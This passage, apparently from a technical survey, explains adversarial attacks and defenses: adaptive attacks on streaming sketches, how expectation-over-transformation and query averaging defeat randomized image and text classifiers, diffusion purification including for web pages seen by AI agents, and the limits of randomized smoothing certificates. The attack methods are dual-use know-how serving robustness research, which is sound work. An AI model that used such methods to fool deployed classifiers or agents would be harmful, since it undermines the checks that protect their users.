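In 2021, Woodruff and Zhou further reduced the memory needed by estimating how much a statistic has changed since its last careful estimate. If the squared length has risen by 10%, a 10% error in the size of the rise is only a 1% error in the total, so a much smaller sketch can track the rise. For many statistics of streams without deletions, protection against adaptive adversaries now takes little more memory than protection against oblivious ones.

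That isn't true of every problem. Suppose a program receives the links of a network one at a time and must color the nodes so that linked nodes always have different colors. Its output is a whole coloring, so an attacker can add a link between two nodes of the same color. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues report a proof by Chakrabarti, Ghosh and Stoeckl that if each node has at most Δ links, a program that uses about Δ colors against such an attacker needs memory proportional to the number of nodes times Δ. Against an oblivious adversary, memory roughly proportional to the number of nodes is enough.

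### When data can also be deleted

An attacker who can delete data can insert one item, remove it, and repeat. The true squared length then alternates between 1 and 0, and every correct answer has to change with it. A million updates can force a million changes, so an algorithm can no longer save memory by rarely changing its answer. *A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) and other papers reduced the memory needed for such streams by combining methods, but it still grew with a power of the stream's length.

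Hardt and Woodruff showed that a large class of sketches can't be made robust to adaptive inputs. A *linear sketch*, such as the sign sketch, stores only fixed weighted sums of the data. If it has fewer counters than the data has coordinates, some nonzero inputs leave every counter at 0. An attacker who finds one can send either that input or nothing, and no rule for turning counters into estimates can distinguish the two.

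Their attack reveals which directions the counters measure. The attacker submits random vectors and sees only whether the program reports each one as short or long. The vectors reported as long tend to lean slightly toward a direction that the counters measure, so by combining many of them he gets a vector that lies almost entirely among the measured directions. He then removes that direction from his later queries and looks for the next, until he knows nearly everything the sketch measures. The attack works against any rule for computing the answer, even if the sketch has almost as many counters as there are coordinates. Its computing time grows only as a fixed power of the sketch's size, so hiding the signs with cryptography doesn't help.

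This theorem did not directly apply to real streams, because the attack used real numbers with unlimited precision. In 2024 Woodruff and others proved a similar result for counting distinct items. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Hardt and Woodruff's attack to whole numbers of limited size, so no small linear sketch can reliably estimate the length of the data against an adaptive adversary in a stream with deletions. *The Cost of Compression* (2025) shows that the number of queries an attacker needs is on the order of the square of the sketch's size. For 800 counters that is roughly 640,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

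Earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, linear sketches are the best possible method for long fixed streams with deletions. Many researchers also conjectured that withstanding an adaptive adversary would take memory proportional to *n*, the number of possible items, which is no better than storing everything. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) disproved that conjecture with an algorithm that estimates the squared length to within any chosen percentage, using memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of *n*. The algorithm isn't linear as a whole, and it draws new random signs while the stream is running. A linear sketch draws all its signs at the start, which gives an attacker the whole stream to work them out.

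The algorithm keeps an old sketch of the whole stream and, partway through, draws a new one that covers only the later data. Suppose the earlier data are (3, 4), with squared length 25. If the later data are (4, −3), the total is (7, 1), whose squared length is 50, the sum of the two squared lengths. These two vectors are perpendicular, and random directions in many dimensions are nearly so, which is why adding the two estimates usually works. But if the later data are (−3, −4), they cancel the earlier data, so the true answer is 0 and the sum is still 50.

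The program checks the sum against the old sketch. If they disagree, it publishes the old sketch's figure and uses the error to correct a running guess of the earlier data, which improves later estimates. The error carries information about the earlier data because the sum can be badly wrong only when the later data point partly along or against them. For an accuracy of 10%, each correction removes about 1% of the guess's remaining squared error. Getting that error down from 10¹² to 1 takes at most about 2,750 corrections, so the program rarely has to reveal anything from the old sketch. It still has to query the new sketch many times about the later data, and it protects that sketch by repeating the scheme on shorter and shorter stretches.

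The constants are large. The analysis requires each sketch to withstand a number of queries on the order of the square of the number of corrections, or about 7.6 million in this example. The algorithm would save memory only if there were far more possible items than that, as when an operator counts traffic between pairs of Internet addresses. For other statistics, such as the number of distinct items, Gribelyuk and colleagues approximate the answer only to within a constant factor. The memory grows as *n*^(1/*C*), where a larger *C* saves memory but worsens the approximation.

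### Limited computing power and visible memory

Every repair so far works even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. If his computing power is limited, protection can take much less memory. To count distinct items in a stream without deletions, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues scramble each item with a secret key before passing it to an ordinary sketch that ignores repeats. Inserting an old item does nothing, and every new item looks equally random after scrambling, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one new item over another. The method needs extra memory only for a short key. It doesn't protect the sign sketch, which changes when an item repeats. The attack that only adds data exploits this by inserting some items twice.

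A secret key doesn't help against an attacker who can read the program's memory. Woodruff and Zhou call this attacker a white-box adversary. For example, he might watch the channel over which several devices share a summary. If the program uses the sign sketch, he can read the signs and submit a matching input at once, without any tests. Woodruff and Zhou report that, in general, estimating the length of the data against such an attacker takes memory proportional to *n* if his computing power is unlimited.

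If the attacker's computing power is limited, some protection is possible without any secrets. Some nonzero inputs must still leave every counter at 0, but the designer can choose the weights so that finding a suitable one requires solving the Short Integer Solution problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible at large sizes. Even an attacker who reads every weight then cannot construct two different inputs, each with few nonzero entries, that produce the same counters.

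The resulting estimate of the length is crude. With *r* counters, *n* coordinates and whole-number entries no larger than *M*, Woodruff and Zhou give an error factor of *M*√(*n*/*r*), which is 100 for a million coordinates, 10,000 counters and entries up to 10. If the input has at most about *r* nonzero entries, the program can recover it exactly. Otherwise the input's length is between √*r* and *M*√*n*, so any estimate in that range is off by at most a factor of *M*√(*n*/*r*).

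## Why did neural-network defenses based on randomness fail?

Attackers have beaten many randomized neural networks without learning anything about the random draw, whereas fooling a sketch requires learning something about its draw.

An image classifier is a neural network that uses the brightness of an image's pixels to calculate a score for each category, such as "cat" or "truck". It then picks the category with the highest score. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the classifier gets it wrong. Around 2018, several research groups tried to prevent these errors by making part of the calculation random.

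### Searching by slope

Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change each brightness value. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner mostly use a limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small color pictures, has 3,072 brightness values.

Random changes of this size rarely matter, but an attacker can choose changes that add up. Suppose a score is the sum of the 3,072 values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If the attacker moves every value by 0.031 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 95. If each value instead moves up or down by 0.031 at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by less than 2. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave like such a sum when the changes are small.

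To find the right directions, the attacker uses the *gradient*, a list of slopes that shows how much a measure of the network's error rises when each brightness value rises slightly. The software that trains networks can calculate all the slopes in one pass. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual procedure:

1. Calculate the gradient of the error for the current image.
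2. Move every value a small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the error.
3. If a value has moved past the limit, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that attacks reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 0%. To calculate a network's gradients directly, attackers need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most of these studies follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker has them.

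### Making the target move

One defense, by Xie and colleagues, resized each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. There are 12,528 possible results, or almost 14 bits of entropy. The defense came second in a 2017 competition. Another defense, stochastic activation pruning, switched off a random selection of the network's internal units each time it classified an image. Some groups drew the network's weights at random.

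The most elaborate of these defenses was the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. It picked several changes from a large collection, such as rotating, blurring, recoloring or compressing the image, and applied them in random order. Raff and colleagues reported an accuracy under attack 24 times that of earlier defenses.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) quotes some of the early claims for randomness. Xie and colleagues wrote that randomization made the network "much more robust", and Raff and colleagues saw randomness as a way to make decisions that even an omnipotent adversary could not trivially circumvent. But Arnab and colleagues had already found in 2017 that transforming the input helped considerably if the attacker ignored the transformation, while the gains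 were "rather marginal" if the attacker accounted for it.

### Averaging at home

Randomness does disrupt the simple search. Suppose a defense chooses between two versions of a classifier by coin toss, and the attacker can change two input values by amounts *u* and *v*, each between −1 and 1. The margin is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories, and the classifier makes a mistake when the margin is negative.

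- Version A has the margin 3 − 6*u* + 2*v*.
- Version B has the margin 3 + 2*u* − 6*v*.

If the attacker studies only version A, he chooses *u* = 1 and *v* = −1. This gives A a margin of −5 but B a margin of 11, so he succeeds half the time. If he draws a version at random for each step of his search, the A steps raise *u* and lower *v*, the B steps do the opposite, and on average they cancel.

The attacker does better by raising both *u* and *v* to lower the average of the two margins, which is 3 − 2*u* − 2*v*. At *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, the margin is −1 in both versions, so he succeeds every time without knowing how the coin landed.

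Real defenses have too many possible draws to list, but the attacker can estimate the average. Athalye and colleagues used a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which relies on the identity

∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇ *f*(*t*(*x*))]

Here *x* is the image, *t* is the random transformation, *f* is the quantity the attacker wants to change, E means the average over all draws, and ∇ means the gradient. The identity holds because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The attacker therefore works as follows:

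1. Draw several random transformations on his own computer from the defender's distribution.
2. Calculate the gradient for each one.
3. Average the gradients and take a small step.
4. Repeat with new draws.

In the coin example, a single draw never leads the attacker to raise both values. Two draws do so half the time, and ten draws 89% of the time.

An attacker using EOT simulates the defense himself, averages over its random choices, and sends only the finished image, so limiting queries doesn't help. The resizing defense's 14 bits of entropy don't help either, because the attacker never has to guess the defender's random choice. With randomized memory layouts, an address that is right for one layout is wrong for nearly all others, but a classifier has to recognize an unaltered photograph under almost every random choice. Its randomized versions therefore have to behave alike, which probably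 explains why they tend to share the same mistakes.

### Before and after

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, through randomness or in other ways. The researchers completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh.

Xie and colleagues tested their resizing defense against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and rejected a test with many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those few patterns, and that expectation over transformation (EOT), with new patterns at each step, reduced accuracy to zero. The original test of activation pruning took only one step along the gradient from a single random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws per step, together with fixing a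 numerical fault, also reduced that defense's accuracy to zero.

The two defenses that withstood attack trained the network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and used no randomness of this kind. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Four years later, Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, whose designers could not release the original code, and tested it on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories. They then built the strongest defense of this type that they could, automatically tuning the strength and frequency of 33 transformations. The table shows accuracy under the earlier attacks and under the best attacks from the later studies.

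| Defense | Test images | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 29.9% |

The earlier attack in the last two rows was a standard version of EOT, so even a sound method can give misleading results if the search is poor. Its gradients varied so much between random draws that an average of ten was still noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the network's scores before calculating the error and by giving less weight to the parts of the network whose gradients vary most. They also used momentum, which carries some of each step's direction into the next and so averages over many steps. On Imagenette, momentum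 alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results leveled off.

On CIFAR-10, the randomized defense had 29.9% accuracy, so it gave some protection against this attack. But in the same tests, adversarial training achieved 45% to 47% without randomness and only 41% when combined with random transformations.

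### How tests went wrong

Some transformations have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a slight change to a number usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient there is zero. Attackers get around this by using the real transformation in the forward pass and a smooth substitute when they calculate the gradient.

Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate BaRT's transformations for this purpose, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that some of the imitations were poor. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel-wide image can move its contents a long way, but each point in an imitation's output could depend only on points up to 11 pixels away. On a version of BaRT without the rounding problem, an attack using the imitations left 65% accuracy, and one using exact gradients left 26%. An attack that treated the transformations as if they did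 nothing left 41%, so it was more effective than the attack using the imitations.

Random answers also make it hard to decide when an attack has succeeded. Suppose a classifier gets an image right 90% of the time. A researcher who tries 100 slightly different versions and stops at the first mistake will almost certainly find one, even if none of the changes had any effect. Athalye and colleagues guarded against this by also checking whether the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. But that rule can miss successful attacks. If an attack makes the classifier get an image wrong 90% of the time, there is still a 65% chance that it is right at least once in ten tries, in which case the defense is counted as successful.

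Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, proposed judging a random defense by its average scores over many draws. The answers for many of their images varied between runs with about 10 draws per decision but were consistent with about 150.

Stopping at the first mistake also makes attacks weaker. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed mainly for classifiers without randomness, usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier mislabels it. On Imagenette, the tuned defense had 85% accuracy against AutoAttack and 6% against the attack that continued after the first mistake.

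An attacker who can resubmit the same image needs it to fool the classifier only once. If the classifier gets the image right 99% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 submissions is 63%. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor". They compared two versions of a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image, one that draws new noise for every submission and one that always uses the same noise. The fixed-noise version gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting gains nothing. The random version became less robust as the number of attempts rose, even with 100 copies per vote.

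Fixing the noise lets an attacker who knows it tailor an image to those exact draws, and it rules out the kind of proof that randomized smoothing provides. In the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, however, fixing the noise made almost no difference once the classifier used about five noisy copies of the image. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing every random defense alongside a version without it, which also shows how much of the protection comes from the randomness.

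### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness helps more when the attacker can only submit images to the network, for example through a company's website. The attacker can't calculate a gradient, so they estimate one by changing an image slightly and comparing the scores.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that a query-based attacker assumes each score belongs to exactly the image he sent. If the service adds a little noise to each image before scoring it, he can't tell whether his edit or the noise changed the score. They report that such noise neutralized most of the eight query-based attacks they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

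Noise can force an attacker to make many more queries. Suppose an edit changes the score by 0.001, and the noise shifts each returned score by about 0.01. Without noise, the attacker needs two queries to tell whether the edit helped, but with noise, comparing two scores gives the right answer only 53% of the time. To be right about 98% of the time, the attacker has to repeat each query 800 times and average the scores, which takes 1,600 queries instead of 2. An attack that would otherwise need 10,000 queries would then need 8 million. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of queries needed.

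These figures overstate the protection in some ways. An attacker can tolerate many wrong verdicts as long as most are right, so he needs fewer repeated queries. He can also make larger edits. If an edit five times as large changes the score by 0.005, 64 queries are enough. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's edits. More noise therefore protects better, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on honest images. Qin and colleagues reduce this loss by training the network further on noisy images.

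Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to text classifiers in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. Many attacks on these classifiers remove or hide one word at a time to see which words matter most, then replace the important ones with synonyms. Hoang and colleagues add noise inside the network so that the attacker picks the wrong words.

Their analysis also shows how to get around the defense. They prove that, when the noise is small, the measured importance of a word varies randomly around its true importance, so an attacker can average the noise away by repeating every query. For a 20-word sentence, the attacker needs 21 queries without noise. Repeating each one 100 times makes the error ten times smaller and raises the total to 2,100. The extra queries are a serious obstacle if the service allows only a few hundred, but a minor one if it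 allows millions.

Noisy answers also do little against an attacker who builds his own classifier, finds adversarial examples for it and submits those, since he doesn't need the service's scores. However, examples that fool one network often don't fool another.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one to clean images before classification. It adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. The method can protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

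Calculating the exact gradient through such a process normally requires storing every step in memory, which is too much for many graphics cards, so early tests used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, instead saved only the image and the noise at each step, then recalculated the steps while working backward. This takes about twice as long as the normal method, but additional steps need no extra graphics memory. They combined it with EOT over 20 draws and judged the results by the average of 50 new draws.

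| Defense | Test images | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy under exact gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure with the ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet | 40.9% | 22% |
| Energy-based cleaning | CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

The last row is a defense from *Stochastic Security*, which cleans an image in 1,500 small random steps guided by a different kind of model. Hill co-wrote both that paper and the one that attacks the defense. The 6.1% is for a version that Du and colleagues retrained with smoother internal functions, because the original gave no useful exact gradients. The original still scored 53.5% against an approximate attack. Its robustness is probably also mostly illusory, since the two versions have similar designs, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

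On the same hardware, the stronger attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image, while the weaker, approximate attack from the DiffPure paper took 23.

Du and colleagues also found that lucky draws had flattered an earlier attack. The paper introducing that attack, DiffAttack, had reported that DiffPure kept 46.9% accuracy. When Du and colleagues ran it and checked the final images with 50 draws each, DiffPure kept 61.6%. (The two figures may come from different images, which could explain some of the gap.)

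Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure with its published attack, which is now known to be weak. DiffPure scored 88% with random noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with only one. Some of the 21-point gap between random noise and a single fixed pattern may therefore reflect how easily randomness disrupts this attack.

DiffPure's remaining 42.8% accuracy is still far above the 0% of an undefended classifier. It is close to the 45% to 47% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same limit on changes, although the tests used different images. A better attack could lower it further, but even this one took nine days on a workstation with three graphics cards for 510 images. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a smaller attack on a weaker, nine-step purifier. That attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors,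 and by a worst-case measure, 14.1% of 64 images survived 100 steps of it. This measure probably exaggerates the attacker's success, because purification sometimes causes mistakes by chance.

New purification defenses continue to appear, and the quality of their tests varies. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and gives the attacker the seed, much as Lucas and colleagues recommended, but its tests rely on approximate gradients. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with similar approximations, it kept 86% accuracy, about twice its accuracy under exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) uses only 38 denoising steps, which makes exact gradients practical, and averages over 20 draws.

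*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) extends such tests to web pages that AI agents view as images. Its attack differentiates through the purifier and averages over the purifier's noise. Rechecking the results with 32 new draws of the noise changed the main purifiers' accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points. Running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack had stopped too early for the second one. The two purifiers still scored 30% and 35% in a check on ten pages where the attacker could change each brightness value by up to 128 of its 256 levels. Changes that large can turn any page a uniform gray, so an attack at full strength should leave the agent guessing. Ten pages are too few to tell whether the agent did better than guessing.

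## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and where does the guarantee end?

An attacker who averages over a randomized classifier's choices looks for an image on which the average answer is wrong. Randomized smoothing uses that average answer as the classifier's output, which makes it possible to prove that no small perturbation of an image will change the output.

Smoothing starts with any existing network, called the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every brightness value in each copy, and has the base classifier label all the copies. The *smoothed classifier* gives the label that the base classifier would give most often over all possible noise. The defender chooses the noise's standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the copies look extremely grainy.

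Let *p* be the probability of the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the brightness values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. It is 0 for *p* = 0.5, 0.84 for 0.8 and 2.33 for 0.99, so σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99 give a certified radius of 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by 8 of the 256 brightness levels each.

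The idea came from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and others with the first guarantee of this kind. Noise that hides whether one patient's record has changed can also hide a small change to an image. If the change multiplies or divides each label's probability by at most e^ε, then a label that was more than e^(2ε) times as likely as any other remains the most likely. This argument gave smaller radii than necessary. Li and others proved a stronger version, and the formula above gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from *p* and σ alone.

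### The worst possible base classifier

Suppose the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph as a cat, and we know nothing else about the classifier. An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance *D* moves all of its noisy copies by the same distance. The proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that matches the 99% figure and would lose cat votes fastest as *D* grows.

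1. For each possible noisy copy, compare how likely it is after the move with how likely it was before.
2. To lose as many votes as possible, the base classifier should say "cat" on the copies that become relatively rarest, until they add up to 99% of the original cloud.
3. With Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the move, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore says "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and something else on the other side.
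4. Along that direction, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. A boundary with 99% of the copies on the cat side lies 2.33σ from the original image, which is 1.16 when σ = 0.5.
5. After the move, the boundary is 1.16 − *D* from the new image. As long as this is above zero, most copies are still on the cat side.

A move of 1 leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the votes, while a move of 1.2 could leave it with 47%. Every other base classifier that starts at 99% does at least as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's internal workings. The limit of 1.16 is exact, because with that flat boundary the majority vote changes just beyond it.

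The proof gives a larger radius if the defender also knows the probability of the runner-up. With probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the top two labels, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)). If "cat" gets 60% of the votes and "dog" gets 20%, the radius is 0.27 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.13 from the formula that uses only *p*₁.

Expectation over transformation, the averaging method that defeated many randomized classifiers, doesn't help an attacker break this guarantee. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the average answer for every image. The smoothed classifier's prediction is defined as the network's most common answer under noise, so there is no secret random draw for the attacker to discover.

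### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so defenders estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first label 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then label 100,000 new copies and count how many agree. They use new copies because the guessed class may have won the first sample by chance. From the count, they calculate a lower bound on *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence and put it into the formula. If the bound isn't above 1/2, the procedure abstains.

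The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. After *n* unanimous votes, the lower bound on *p* at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/*n*). At σ = 0.5, this bound limits the radius as follows.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on *p* | Largest certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
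| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

The radius can also be too large, with probability up to 0.1% per image. This does harm only if the label changes within the extra distance.

Certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. A defender who only wants the label can use far fewer noisy copies than certification requires. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the smoothed classifier was right 65% of the time, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

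An attacker can exploit these abstentions. Inside the certified radius he can't change the majority, but he may be able to shrink it until the vote is nearly tied, so the classifier usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

Because the defender counts a finite number of votes, it again matters whether the attacker knows the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states the usual condition that the defender draws new noise for every query and the attacker must choose his image without knowing that noise. The noise doesn't have to stay secret afterward.

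### Small distances in a large space

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 brightness values. An attacker who spreads a Euclidean distance of 1.9 evenly over them can change each by 1.9/√150,528, or about 0.005, which is a little more than one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

Most of the attacks on randomized networks could change each value by at most 8 levels. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by that much covers a distance of 12.2. Certifying that distance would require a σ of about 3.2, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. The noise would then have a standard deviation about three times the range from black to white, leaving the base classifier almost nothing to recognize.

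The problem is easier on small images but doesn't go away. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, changing every value by 8 levels is a distance of 1.74. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), the best *certified accuracy* at a radius of 1.75 was 8.8%, which is the share of test images labeled correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.75. Adversarial training kept 45% to 47% accuracy against attacks limited to 8 levels. A better attack could lower that accuracy, while the certified 8.8% holds against any attack within the radius, apart from sampling error. Part of the gap exists because the certificate must also cover attacks that concentrate the whole distance on a few pixels.

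Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Shrinking a picture from 224 pixels wide to 56 averages each block of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger picture can therefore take four times as much noise and stay equally recognizable, which makes the certified radius four times as large. But the larger picture also has 16 times as many values, and changing all of them by one level covers four times the distance, so the change per value that smoothing can certify stays the same.

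When an attacker can change every input value, the largest change per value that smoothing can certify with a fixed amount of noise shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values. In 2020, three groups, led by Avrim Blum, Aounon Kumar and Greg Yang, proved limits of this kind for broad families of noise distributions, so choosing another kind of noise doesn't solve the problem.

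Some changes that leave the subject of a picture obvious fall far outside any of these radii. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by half the brightness range moves the image a distance of about 17. Rotating a photograph slightly can change the values along every edge in it.

### What a certificate costs

Smoothing makes a classifier less accurate on unattacked images because it has to recognize them through noise. The theorem accepts any base classifier, but one that often misclassifies noisy images gives the correct class few votes, which leaves a small certified radius or none. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with the same noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training.

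Another method, by Carlini and others (2022), uses a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It resembles DiffPure but also counts votes across the copies, so the theorem applies to the whole system. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. All rows except the first come from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 copies per image.

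| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 57% to 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The second row shows 0% because even a unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Larger noise raises that limit but lowers accuracy at smaller radii.

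The last row is the method that Sun and colleagues propose. The noise level that gives the largest radius differs between images, so a separate network selects it for each one. The proof would fail if a small change to the image could switch the noise level, so they smooth this network too and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the certified radii for the noise level and the classification, and the two failure probabilities add up. The method took 22.6 seconds per input on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. It beats an earlier adaptive-noise method at most radii. But in this table, a defender who cares about radii up to 1 does slightly better with σ = 0.5 for every image. The method mainly helps someone who wants some protection at a radius of 2 without giving up accuracy on unaltered images.

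Many researchers have tried to reduce the number of copies. For an image with *p* = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, cutting the copies from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the certified radius only from about 0.41 to 0.35. The loss is much larger for images where the classifier gives nearly every copy the same label.

Zargarbashi and colleagues go further and weaken the guarantee. Their test looks at one noisy copy of an image, and they set its strictness with a sample of unlabeled images. The chance that it approves an answer changed by an attack is at most 5%, averaged over many future images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies per image certified 70% of images. The one-copy test approved 56%, using 50 copies to choose the label and one for the test. When they ran full smoothing on the images that the test rejected, the total rose to 72%, with an average of 829 copies per image.

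Even if failures average 5%, they might all be in one category, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately starts from images in that category. Ordinary smoothing doesn't have this gap because its failure limit applies to each image separately.

Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with calculation. They run the image through the network once, then use a linear approximation of the network near that image to estimate how noise would change its scores. Sampling from this estimate takes much less computation, and they report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They claim formal guarantees for the method, but the confidence bound limits only the error from sampling the estimate. The estimate itself relies on an approximation meant for small noise, so any certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

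### Votes that should have counted

The proof fails if the defender changes how votes are counted, for example by ignoring noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that applying the usual formula to the remaining votes can produce false certificates. If a filter discards nine out of ten copies and "cat" wins 90% of the rest, "cat" has won only 9% of all copies, which is the share the proof uses.

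In their smallest example, the input is a single brightness value and σ = 1. A filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which count as votes for label 0, and copies above 1, which count as votes for label 1. For an input of −0.1, 18.4% of copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1. Label 0 therefore gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula certifies a radius of 0.19. But the two labels tie at an input of 0, which is 0.1 away, and just beyond 0 label 1 wins because more copies fall above 1 than below −1. As the input moves, the total number of votes changes along with the split.

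Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this without extra runs of the network. The formula for the top two labels, applied to 18.4% and 13.6%, then gives a radius of 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also examined a published defense with a confidence filter and found images whose labels changed inside the radii calculated from the remaining votes alone. A step that treats every copy alike after the noise is added, such as removing noise with a diffusion model, does not invalidate the guarantee.

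### Noise that isn't Gaussian

The theorem also assumes that the noise follows the intended bell curve. Suppose a faulty or malicious random-number generator returns values with half the intended spread. The copies are cleaner than they should be, so the base classifier gives the same label more often and *p* rises. The formula still multiplies by the intended σ, so the certified radius is at least twice what the proof supports. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed in 2023 that someone who controls the source of randomness can make certificates far too large or too small, with changes subtle enough to pass the US standards agency's tests for random numbers. They called for stricter tests. A defender can also avoid relying on a supplier by running her own cryptographic generator.

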